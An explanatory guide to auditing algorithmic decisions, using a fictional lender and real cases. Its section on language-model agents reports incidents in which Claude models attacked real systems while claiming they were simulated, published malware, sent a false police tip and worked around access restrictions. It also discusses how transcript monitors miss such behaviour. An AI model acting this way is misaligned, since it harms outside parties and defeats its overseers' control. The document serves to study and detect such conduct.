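A hiring system's log doesn't record when people give up looking for work after several rejections, or when they never apply because a friend had a bad experience. A lender might see fewer applications from one part of town, but its log can't show whether people there stopped needing loans, went to a more expensive lender or assumed they would be refused.

Outside statistics can help narrow this down. If members of group B own 40% of the small businesses in the area but make only 20% of the applications for business loans, something is keeping them from applying, though it may have nothing to do with the model. For hiring, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that US agencies use the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of households, to monitor unemployment and how long job searches last. The survey doesn't record which software rejected someone, so agencies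 could use it to detect a change in the job market but couldn't easily trace the change to one provider.

To learn why people stay away, the lender has to ask them. It could call 200 refused applicants six months later and ask whether they found another loan, what it cost and whether they would apply again. It also needs to survey people who never applied, perhaps through a local business association, since the lender has no list of them. The people who are angriest or worst off may not answer, so the lender should report how many people it contacted as well as how many replied.

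## Tracing an effect to its source and deciding whether it was designed

Group B received 150 fewer business loans than it would have at group A's approval rate. The lender needs to know what caused the shortfall and whether anyone intended it. A reviewer can test for causes by rerunning decisions with something changed. Reruns can't show intent, so the reviewer has to look for evidence of it in what people wrote at the time.

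Reviewers can easily confuse the source of an effect with the intent behind it. A reviewer who traces most of a gap to one input may conclude that the lender designed the gap, even if nobody there had thought about group B. A reviewer who finds a hostile email may make the opposite mistake and assume that it explains the gap, though the model may never have reflected what the email's author wanted.

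### Comparing recommendations with final decisions

The simplest test compares only two fields of the log, the model's recommendation and the loan officer's decision. The model recommended approving 380 of group B's 1,000 business applicants, and the officers approved 350. Overrides therefore account for 30 of the 150 missing approvals, and the other 120 were already missing from the recommendations. For group A, the model recommended 2,000 approvals and the officers granted the same number.

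These are net figures. The officers may have refused 30 people in group B whom the model would have approved, or they may have refused 80 such people and approved 50 whom the model would have refused. In the second case, the choice of officer mattered to many more people. The reviewer should count overrides in each direction for both groups, since the net change of zero in group A could also be the result of many overrides that cancel out.

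DUO, the Dutch student-grant agency, also used a formula to rate students' risk and left staff to decide whom to visit. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports official figures showing that students of non-European descent got more visits even when they were rated low-risk. Scores can vary within the low-risk range, so the formula may explain some of the difference. But a reviewer who looked only at the formula's ratings would probably have missed part of the problem.

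### Replaying the log without one input

To measure the effect of length of relationship, the reviewer gives every business applicant the same value for it, such as the median, and reruns the model. Recommended approvals for group B rise from 380 to 470. Group A's total stays at 2,000 because the number of newer customers who gain approval equals the number of long-standing customers who lose it. Length of relationship therefore accounts for 90 of the missing approvals.

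Reviewers have to check group A's total because it sets the number of approvals group B needs for parity. If the replay had raised group A's approvals to 2,200, or 55%, group B would have needed 550. It would still have been 80 short, so the replay would have reduced the shortfall of 120 recommendations by only 40.

The lender could also retrain the model without the input, but that may give a different answer because the retrained model can put more weight on related inputs, such as time in the current job. Fixing the value measures what the input did in the system that applicants faced, while retraining estimates what would happen if the lender dropped the input. A report should state which method the reviewer used.

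### Changing one fact about one person

A refused applicant mostly cares about their own case. The reviewer can change one attribute in that person's entry, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes. This works well for inputs such as income. But the lender's model doesn't use group membership, so switching an applicant from B to A leaves the score unchanged. The test therefore doesn't show that one of the model's inputs reduces group B's recommendations by 90.

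Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, deals with this by also changing any inputs that the auditor has marked as proxies, or stand-ins, for a protected trait. The method sets them all to the favoured group's values, scores the person again and flags the decision if the outcome changes. Barach tested it on two public datasets, training a simple model on each to use in place of a real system. On the dataset of census records, where the model "accepted" people it expected to earn over $50,000, 8% of decisions changed. The score of one rejected woman, who was over 40 and not white, rose from 28.1 points to 66.3, enough for acceptance.

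Barach suggests that people first review the cases whose scores changed the most. Half of the rejections that became acceptances were among the 1% of decisions with the largest changes. This is less useful than it seems, because a reviewer who has rerun every case to measure the changes already has the full list of rejections that became acceptances.

Barach tried to correct the decisions by switching every flagged one to its new outcome. This raised the impact ratio for women from 0.078 to 0.449 and the ratio for non-white people from 0.386 to 0.582. Both are still well below 0.80, because inputs that the method treats as merit, such as education and working hours, are related to sex and race. Only 0.9% of all decisions changed from rejection to acceptance, so nearly nine in ten of the switches turned an acceptance into a rejection. The ratio for women must therefore have risen partly because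 fewer men were accepted.

A method like this also depends on someone choosing the proxies. The lender and its critics would argue about whether length of relationship is a proxy for group membership or a fair sign of fraud risk.

### Moving the threshold

The reviewer can recount the recommendations at other thresholds using only the logged scores. Suppose 20% of group B's business applicants and 10% of group A's scored between 0.80 and the actual threshold of 0.85. At 0.80, the model would recommend 58% of group B and 60% of group A, and the gap would shrink from 12 points to 2. Most of the original gap would then depend on how cautious the lender chose to be. If the gap stayed about the same at every threshold, the reviewer would learn more from examining the model's inputs.

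Such a result would be consistent with the replay. An applicant who scored 0.83 might have been approved with a lower threshold, or with the same threshold and no penalty for being a new customer. Both tests would count that person, so the reviewer can't add the two results together.

### Checking whether the surroundings changed

A gap can widen or narrow while the system stays the same. Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, revalues homes for property tax every three years, and it long overvalued cheap homes relative to expensive ones. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) compares these official values with sale prices. In the southern suburbs in 2017, a home that sold for twice as much as another had an official value about 27% lower as a share of its price. That figure fell to about 23% before the county revalued any homes, because prices were rising fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods.

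The county then introduced a machine-learning model, one region at a time. In Chicago in 2021, the equivalent figure fell from about 26% to 14%. In the southern suburbs in 2023, the same system made no detectable difference. The market had already removed part of the problem there, and the boom in cheap neighbourhoods stalled that year, which left the new values too high. Liu can't separate the model's effect from that of the better data and new procedures that came with it, and the Chicago result is only borderline significant in one of the two main analyses. Still, anyone who studied only one region could easily have credited or blamed the model for the effects of changing house prices.

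As long as someone kept the old model, the lender can check for this by running last year's applicants through the current model and this year's through the old one. If the old model also produces a wider gap for this year's applicants, the people applying have changed, perhaps because an advertising campaign brought in many new customers from group B. If the current model produces a wider gap for both years' applicants, the change in the model is the more likely cause.

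### Dividing up the shortfall

The comparison and the replay together give this account of the 150:

| Situation | Approvals for group B | Approvals recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Actual decisions | 350 | |
| Without overrides | 380 | 30 |
| Without overrides or length of relationship | 470 | 90 |
| At group A's approval rate | 500 | 30 (unexplained) |

The share attributed to each cause depends on which one the reviewer removes first. Suppose the reviewer starts with length of relationship and keeps the officers' overrides. The officers' decisions can't be rerun, so the reviewer has to guess what they would have done with 470 recommendations. If they had cut these by the same proportion as the original 380, they would have approved 433. Length of relationship would then account for 83 missing approvals and overrides for 37.

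Neither order is the correct one. Some analysts average the results over every possible order, which here gives 86.5 and 33.5. These averages are called Shapley values in game theory. It is simpler to report that length of relationship accounts for 83 to 90, and to state the guess about the officers.

The manager who compared new customers with new customers also got 90, but the two methods can give different results. The comparison controlled for every difference between new and long-standing customers, while the replay removed only the model's use of one input.

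The last 30 have no known cause. They make up the difference between approval rates of 47% and 50%, which has a z-score of about 1.7 and so could be due to chance. Group B's applicants may also have had lower incomes or more debt. The reviewer can replay the log with each of the other inputs removed in turn, and shouldn't attribute the last 30 to discrimination or chance until there is evidence for one.

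### Sorting effects by intention

Next, the reviewer compares each cause with the list of expected effects and the documents the list was based on, and puts the effect into one of five classes.

| Class | Evidence that settles it | Where reviewers may disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at | A record from before the decision names the effect as a goal | Whether the stated goal was the real one |
| Foreseen and accepted | Somebody predicted the effect, and a person with authority went ahead | Whether that person saw the prediction |
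| Foreseeable but unrecorded | Information available at the time pointed to the effect, but no record mentions it | How much checking was reasonable |
| Unforeseeable | Nothing available at the time pointed to the effect | Whether anyone searched hard enough to be sure |
| Caused by use outside the design | Instructions or a contract ruled out the use that caused the effect | Whether the provider should have expected that use |

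Effects in the first class are designed outcomes, and the rest are side effects.

Whether an effect was foreseeable is the hardest question to settle, because almost anything looks obvious once it has happened. As a precaution, the reviewer can give the original plans to a colleague who hasn't seen the results and ask what might go wrong. If the colleague soon mentions the effect, it was probably foreseeable. The reviewer can also check how much work it takes to find the problem in data the organisation held on the day of the decision.

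An effect can change class when people learn about it. Suppose the lender learns in January that group B loses about 90 loans a year because length of relationship is an input. If the lender keeps the input because fraud has fallen, the loans group B loses from then on are foreseen and accepted. If a manager keeps it because they would rather have fewer customers from group B, those losses are aimed at. Refusals from before January stay in their original class. The lender needs some time to investigate the finding, and reviewers may disagree about when a delay amounts to a decision to keep the input.

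The lender added length of relationship as an input to reduce fraud, and none of its records mention group B. But the 90 approvals lost through that input were foreseeable, because most of group B's business applicants were new customers and most of group A's weren't. If the previous year's figures were similar, somebody could have spotted the problem in an afternoon.

How to classify the 30 lost through overrides depends on what the lender told the officers to do. If it told them to override only when an application contained a factual error, and most of these files contain none, the loss comes from use outside the design. If it told them to use their own judgement, it had good reason to check their overrides, and the loss was foreseeable but unrecorded. The remaining 30 can't be classified until somebody finds the cause.

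### The health-care algorithm that predicted costs

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the source of Ragnedda and Ruiu's example of a US health-care algorithm. Its data were unusually good, covering the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large hospital. The hospital used the scores to choose patients for a programme of extra care. Race wasn't an input, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that qualified people for the programme automatically, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

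The algorithm predicted each patient's costs for the following year about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, largely because they received less care. A reviewer who checked the scores only against costs would have found almost nothing wrong.

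The study's best-known figure, that correcting the bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a simulation. The researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. Ragnedda and Ruiu wrongly describe the increase as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. When the researchers trained models on the hospital's data to predict chronic conditions instead of cost, the Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14.1% to 26.7%. That result is a better guide to what a hospital could expect from changing the target.

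Doctors could enrol patients who scored too low to qualify automatically, but they did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

The company intended the system to predict cost, partly because the programme was meant to save money. The racial gap best fits the category "foreseeable but unrecorded", since researchers had known for at least two decades that less was spent on Black patients than on others with the same needs. Predicting cost was normal practice in the industry, which shows how widespread the oversight was, but the gap was still foreseeable because the research was available to anyone who looked. The company's internal records could change this classification, for example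 if they contained a warning from a member of staff.

After the study, Optum, the company behind the algorithm, repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and got the same result. A trial version that predicted a mixture of health and cost reduced the excess illness among Black patients by 84%. New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. Any company that knew about the study and kept using cost alone would have foreseen and accepted the gap.

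### Uber and the effect it wanted

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over software that deactivated drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that the software suspended drivers when it flagged suspected fraud or when their ratings were too low, and permanently deactivated some whose ratings stayed low. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

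The system was meant to suspend these drivers, so the effect was intended, and it was also what the drivers complained about. PPC Land, a trade publication, explains that EU data-protection law allows a company to score and deactivate drivers but generally forbids leaving a decision with such serious consequences to software alone. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". The authority also found that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about the process.

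Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that its policies include human review, that it had never automated permanent deactivations, and that it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A log that recorded who reviewed each case and how long they took would do much to settle the disagreement.

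A reviewer who searched only for side effects would have missed this problem. Sorting effects into the five classes wouldn't have revealed it either, because the classes describe why an effect came about, not whether the organisation was allowed to produce it that way. There were probably side effects too, since some suspended drivers must have been innocent. Uber presumably expected these mistakes, because it gave drivers a way to dispute a suspension, so they would count as foreseen and accepted.

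The invented lender has an officer sign every decision, but that might not be enough in the EU. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority's draft guidance from 2025 requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the software and to do so when necessary. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds may not qualify. The rule could also change, because the European Commission has proposed letting companies automate some of these decisions even when a person could make them.

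### The Dutch student-grant checks

DUO's formula gave each student between 0 and 180 points, and Holstege and colleagues report that 60 or more meant high risk. Vocational students and students who lived near their parents scored higher, and both groups included more people with a non-European migration background. The formula had only three inputs, so replaying it would have been simple. But the agency went a long time without evaluating the system, which the education minister called "worrying", according to Erasmus Magazine's *Government apologises for discrimination by DUO in fraud detection*.

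The formula drew on the "experience" of DUO's investigators (DutchNews.nl, 2024). If they had mostly visited certain kinds of students, they would mostly have caught those kinds, and the formula could have repeated the pattern. DutchNews.nl also reports that officials visited almost 27,000 students between 2012 and 2023 and accused almost 10,000 of fraud. The accusations are an unreliable measure of fraud because students won one in four of the cases that went to court.

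EU law allows a neutral rule that disadvantages one group if the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to pursue it. Preventing fraud is a legitimate aim, but to show that the formula was appropriate, DUO would have needed evidence that the formula found fraud better than random visits did. In the data for 2014 and 2019, only 3,179 of the 298,882 students had been manually reviewed, and DUO hadn't chosen them at random.

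The extra scrutiny of vocational students was intended, because the formula deliberately gave them more points. The effect on students with a migration background was at first unrecorded, but it was foreseeable because the national statistics office could have supplied the figures that later exposed it. That effect may later have been foreseen and accepted, well before the system ended. Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports that the education ministry admitted that it and DUO had failed to address earlier "signals indicating that prejudice was a risk".

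Reviewers could reasonably disagree about that last step, because a junior employee's vague worry isn't the same as a director having a table of visits by ethnic background. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) points to the lack of a judicial investigation into the discrimination, which might have established who knew what. The extra visits to low-risk students are even harder to classify. Choosing whom to visit was part of the investigators' job, so those visits count as use outside the design only if the investigators ignored their instructions.

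### Whether intention matters to the people harmed

Wrongly accusing a student of fraud harms them whether or not anyone meant to single them out. New York's regulators likewise called the health-care algorithm's results unlawful "whether intentional or not", as quoted in Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. A Dutch state commission went further and advised public bodies to stop data-driven profiling altogether, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Stop DUO-style fraud detection, advises state commission*. It warned that prohibited distinctions can easily creep in when officials filter people by postcode, education or income.

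An organisation can owe something to the people it harms even if it didn't intend the harm. The Dutch government promised compensation for discrimination that it described as indirect, without requiring anyone to prove a motive. A reviewer should likewise report how many people an effect harmed, and how badly, before discussing whether anyone intended it.

But intention still affects how to fix the problem. If nobody at the lender had thought about group B, removing or reweighting one input and checking the figures every few months may be enough. If a manager wanted fewer customers from group B, the same correction probably won't last, because the manager can find another input that has the same effect. The lender would have to take the decision away from the manager.

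Intention can also determine who is liable. The consumer bureau's new rule excludes disparate impact, which doesn't require intent, from federal lending law, so a claim under that law over the 90 lost approvals could depend on why the lender kept the input. In the EU, indirect discrimination doesn't require intent, and the lender would have to show that the input was an appropriate and necessary way to prevent fraud.

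Asking about intention could reward organisations that avoid looking for problems or writing them down. The "foreseeable but unrecorded" class partly addresses this risk, because a lender that never checked can't call an effect unforeseeable if a simple count would have revealed it.

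## Reviewing the logs of language-model agents

The log of the lender's scoring model has one row per application. Suppose the lender also starts using a language-model agent to collect missing paperwork. The agent reads each file, emails the applicant, checks the documents that come back and marks the file ready for a loan officer. Its log is a transcript that records, in order, the messages it received and wrote, its tool calls (commands to other software, such as an email program) and their results. The number of actions per file might range from three to 200.

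A reviewer can't calculate an approval rate from a transcript, because nobody fixed in advance what counts as a decision. The agent makes a choice whether or not it asks someone for a second payslip. The reviewer also has no threshold to adjust. The agent has instructions in ordinary language instead of a written rule, such as "get whatever you need to confirm income", and sensible people could disagree about what those instructions allow.

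### Stated reasons and real causes

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. This gives the reviewer an explanation, which a scoring model never provides, but the explanation may be wrong. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, learned this from four incidents in which Claude broke into other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

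On July 30, 2026, Anthropic said that in the three incidents it then knew about, Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. Claude regularly wrote in its reasoning that they were. In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

Part of the new evidence came from resampling, in which the researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, edited the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Claude Mythos 5 had published malicious software in a public code library, and 15 outside systems had installed it. Stronger hints that the model was using the real internet made it more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, went ahead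 much less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Resampling is a form of replay, but an agent's actions vary between runs, so the reviewer needs many runs of each version. Twenty runs of each would usually be enough to detect a fall from 80% to 30% in how often the agent takes a given action, but not a fall to 70%.

A single transcript can also make an agent look better than it is. In one of the incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified the target as real. When Anthropic resampled that transcript, the model continued the attack in most reruns.

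The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, saw similar variation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of the institute's 43 test runs (21%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 35%). At that rate, a reviewer who checked one run would find no such actions about four times in five, and a reviewer who checked ten would find none about one time in ten.

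### Turning a transcript into actions to count

The textbook *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a model's output, an agent's decision and the agent's action. It also divides an agent's authority into the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Permitted tools and permitted actions are easy to confuse. For example, an agent with an email tool can write to anyone, but the lender may want it to write only to applicants.

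Actions are the easiest of these to count. The reviewer can make one row for each tool call that changed something or sent information out, and add the permission and instruction the agent had and the effect outside the system. The table has a row for one real action and one for an invented one. The real one happened on July 18, 2026, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) describes what the model did on a Philadelphia police site.

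| | False police tip | Lender's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Submitted a form claiming to have seen someone who matched a description | Emailed an applicant's employer to check her salary |
| Permission held | Could submit forms on websites | Could email any address |
| Instruction given | Perform example tasks; never log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive | Confirm income; don't tell outsiders about an application |
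| Effect outside the system | The police received a false tip, which went to spam | The employer learned that she wanted a loan |

The lender's agent broke a written limit. The police tip is harder to judge, because Claude's instructions didn't rule out submitting forms. Whether the tip broke a limit depends on whether a false lead in a murder case counts as "destructive". Still, hardly anyone who set that task would have approved the tip if Claude had asked first.

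A reviewer should therefore record separately whether the task called for the action, whether a limit forbade it, and whether the person who set the task would have agreed to it. The third judgment is a matter of opinion, so two people should judge the same sample without seeing each other's answers. Their overall agreement can be misleading when most actions are harmless. Suppose each calls 10 of 100 actions unacceptable, and they agree on 90 of the 100. Of the 15 actions that at least one of them objected to, they both objected to only five. They need a clearer definition of "unacceptable" before anyone reviews the rest of the logs.

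The count also depends on whether reviewers count incidents, runs or individual actions. Anthropic's four incidents came from seven test runs, because four runs of one test involved attacks on the same company. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a count of individual actions would be far higher. A rate is usually best based on the number of sessions with at least one unacceptable action. Otherwise an agent that tries the same forbidden command 50 times in one session looks worse than one that breaks a limit in 40 separate sessions.

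Some of an agent's most important choices don't produce a tool call. If the lender's agent never reminds certain applicants that a document is missing, their files expire, but a table of the agent's actions won't show the missing reminders. The reviewer can find them by going through the list of files and checking whether the agent sent a reminder for each one that needed it.

### Anthropic's October 2026 review

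Anthropic found the police tip in a wider search of transcripts. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) sorts the findings into four categories. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed a token or fee that protected some data, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins.

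*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases were found in a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic then extended the review to other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, found none, and then searched for milder ones.

Starting with the worst cases was sensible, but it probably contributed to the delay over the police tip. The transcript review began on July 23, according to a letter to Anthropic from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Casar. Claude had sent the tip five days earlier. Anthropic discovered it on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable.

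The break-ins had gone unnoticed for longer. According to the letter, the earliest happened in April and took about three months to come to light. It adds that Anthropic began looking two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic later found an incident from January, which had gone undetected for about seven months. Its first scan, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator. The lender would have found the same kind of gap by comparing its log with the website's count of submitted forms.

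Anthropic has since cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations until it confirms that new monitoring software catches this behaviour reliably. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, introduced earlier, that checks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting online. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. For behaviour the classifier recognises, this would shorten the delay from months to moments.

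Rijo reports that the new software blocked every case in the October review. This test was necessary but easy, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. Rijo also notes that the company didn't publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or what share of runs showed the behaviour. Without those numbers, outsiders can't calculate how common the behaviour was or tell next year whether it has become rarer.

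### Letting a model read the transcripts

After finding the January incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. That was too many for staff to read, so the company used two stages. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then read those and judged the behaviour in them. The first stage took little computation because the software only had to detect signs of internet access.

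A reader model has to be given a question, such as whether the agent got around a restriction. To find behaviour that nobody thought to ask about, the reviewer can have a model summarise each session in a sentence or two, use software to group similar summaries, and read a few full transcripts from each group. The grouping depends on the quality of the summaries, and a summary of a 30-hour session can easily leave out a single strange email, so it is safer to summarise long sessions in pieces.

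Anthropic's large scan found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Four successes are weak evidence of accuracy, since a reader that misses half of all incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. The company also tested several monitors on the incidents. One type, which reads the model's reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A reviewer can guard against this by giving a second reader only the actions and their results.

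Even an accurate reader raises mostly false alarms when the behaviour is rare. If 100 of a million sessions contain an unacceptable action, and the reader catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there will be 95 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unacceptable action | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Other sessions | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
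| All sessions | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Fewer than one in 100 flagged sessions is a real case. At five minutes per session, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all. The assumed rate of 100 in a million, or 0.01%, isn't unusually low. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's model card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, so the rate per session could be higher.

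A second reader can remove most of the false alarms. If it is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated to the first reader's, it will keep about 90 of the 95 real cases and 100 of the 9,999 false ones, so nearly half of the remaining cases will be real. But two copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so using a copy as the second reader removes far fewer false alarms.

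The reviewer also needs to know what the reader missed. Suppose a person reads 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged sessions and finds nothing wrong. The upper 95% confidence limit is about 3 divided by 3,000, so up to 0.1% of the 989,906 unflagged sessions, or about 990, may be bad. The reader caught 95 cases, so if it missed 990, it caught only about 9% of the bad sessions. A sample of 3,000 is too small to distinguish that reader from the one in the table, which missed five. Lowering the limit to five missed sessions would require reading several hundred thousand sessions.

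Planting known cases in copies of real transcripts takes much less work. If the reader catches 190 of 200 planted cases, its catch rate for cases like those is between about 91% and 97%. Real cases may be harder to spot, particularly if the person who planted the examples also wrote the reader's instructions.

### Unequal treatment based on the agent's guesses

The lender's scoring model is never given an applicant's place of birth, but an agent that reads emails and documents may infer it from a name, a turn of phrase or a foreign diploma, and then treat the person differently. Darapaneni and colleagues cover fairness with respect to inferred attributes in their chapter on ethics, which includes a lab exercise in auditing an agent's action log.

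The lender could run such an audit on its own agent by having a reader model mark every passage in which the agent guesses something about an applicant, along with the clue it used. The reviewer then counts how often the agent takes an action that burdens people, such as requesting extra proof of income. In this invented example, the lender knows from other records which of 1,000 applicants are recent immigrants.

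| Asked for extra proof | Agent guessed "recent immigrant" | No such guess | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent immigrants | 45 of 150 | 10 of 100 | 55 of 250 (22%) |
| Other applicants | 15 of 50 | 70 of 700 | 85 of 750 (11%) |
| All | 60 of 200 (30%) | 80 of 800 (10%) | 140 of 1,000 (14%) |

The gap is 11 percentage points if the reviewer groups people by whether they are immigrants, and 20 if by whether the agent guessed they were. Both are worth reporting. The first shows the harm to immigrants as a group. The second also covers the 50 people whom the agent mistook for immigrants. Fifteen of them had to send extra proof, when only about five would have at the ordinary rate.

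The second comparison also has a weakness. An agent may write down a guess only when it is about to act on it, and omit it otherwise. The requests would then cluster in the "guessed" column even if the guesses made little difference.

Resampling can help settle this. The reviewer restarts each of the 200 sessions just before the agent first mentions the guess, then runs it ten times with the clue replaced (a local diploma instead of a foreign one, for instance) and ten times unedited. If the request rate drops from 30% to around 10%, the clue accounts for most of the difference. If it stays near 30%, those applicants' files probably have something else in common, such as irregular income.

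### How the format of a test affects its result

Researchers also test language models with made-up applications. The results have conflicted, and one suggested reason is that the format of the question varies. A study of charitable aid found that the same models favoured minority applicants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some minority applicants when ranking requests side by side.

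Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, checked whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using names that suggest race and gender, and did not find the reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests.

The order of the candidates affected their rankings about as much as their names did, and perhaps more. In rankings of four, being listed first moved a candidate up by 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the same rankings, which was for race, was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference between the two effects could be due to chance.

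Obvious tests were useless because the models ranked the applications equal every time when only the name differed, and did the same when only a hobby differed. When asked an open question about what such a test was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore relied on disguised tests that mixed the names among stronger and weaker applications. The models picked "fairness test" from a list of possible purposes for 70% of the disguised sets, but gave that answer to an open question for only 2%.

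Vohra and Ravikiran also caught an error in one of their own checks. In the part of the study that tested new wording for the instructions, the applications with Black names happened to be weaker. This made the new wording appear to bias the models against Black candidates by 0.32 points. When the researchers compared the same applications, the gap was 0.01.

These results don't show that the five models are unbiased. The study used only 12 basic applications in each field and signalled race only through names. In lending and triage, it also couldn't rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

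The lender's test should therefore use the same format as its agent's work. If the agent ranks each morning's files for the loan officers, a test that rates files one at a time could miss an effect of the order in which the agent receives them. Suppose the agent tends to rank earlier files higher, the files arrive in alphabetical order, and group B's surnames tend to come late in the alphabet. Group B would then wait longer for a decision even if the agent ignored names. The reviewer can check for this by rerunning the ranking several times with the logged files shuffled and seeing whether group B moves up.

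## Acting on the findings and repeating the review

A review changes nothing until somebody acts on it. The lender has at least four findings that call for a decision.

| Finding | Harm to each person | Number affected in a year | Can the lender undo it? | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of relationship lowers group B's business approvals | A lost business loan | About 90 lost approvals | Partly | Good for the recommendations, weaker for what officers would do |
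| Officers override more approvals for group B | A lost business loan | 30, after subtracting overrides in the other direction | Partly | The count is certain, the reasons unknown |
| Payroll software resets time in the job after parental leave | A lower score, sometimes a refusal | 60 to 800 applicants | Mostly, once the lender finds them | The cause is clear, the number isn't |
| The agent told an employer about a loan application | Lost privacy, perhaps trouble at work | One known case | No | Certain |

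Scoring each column from one to five and multiplying would nearly always rank an irreversible harm to one person below a mild harm to hundreds, without making that choice visible. The employer can't forget about the loan, so the lender should stop the agent that same day from emailing anyone except applicants, which is easy to do. Correcting the payroll error is also easy, and nobody has a reason to object. The other two need more thought, because the lender believes it gets something in return for the harm.

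### Choosing a remedy

Stopping a system makes sense when each extra day of use does serious harm and the fallback is better. The lender's fallback is to have officers decide alone. Group B already lost 30 loans to officers' overrides, so switching off the model might make things worse.

Changing an input or a threshold is quick, and a replay predicts how the recommendations will change. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would shrink the gap in recommendations from 12 points to 2, but it would also add 600 recommended approvals, 400 of them in group A. By the model's estimates, 15% to 20% of those borrowers would default, so the lender would lose money if the estimates are right. Lowering the threshold for group B alone would be disparate treatment.

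Retraining suits a model that learned to predict the wrong thing, like the health-care algorithm that predicted costs. But it also produces a new model, whose side effects nobody has reviewed. The lender could ask officers to give a written reason for overrides and have a second officer check a sample.

The lender may also accept an effect. Someone with the authority to do so should then sign a statement of the reasons, the alternatives considered and the date of the next review. The harm counts as foreseen and accepted from the day the statement is signed.

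### Whether to remove length of relationship

| | Remove it | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended approvals in group B | 470 of 1,000 | 380 of 1,000 |
| Recommended approvals in group A | 2,000 of 4,000, with newer customers replacing some long-standing ones | 2,000 of 4,000 |
| Impact ratio of the recommendations | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Fraud losses | May rise | Stay lower, if the input is what lowered them |

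At the lender's break-even rate of 15%, up to 13 of the 90 extra loans could default before the lender lost money on them overall. The limit would be lower if fraud caused the losses, since a fraudster usually repays nothing.

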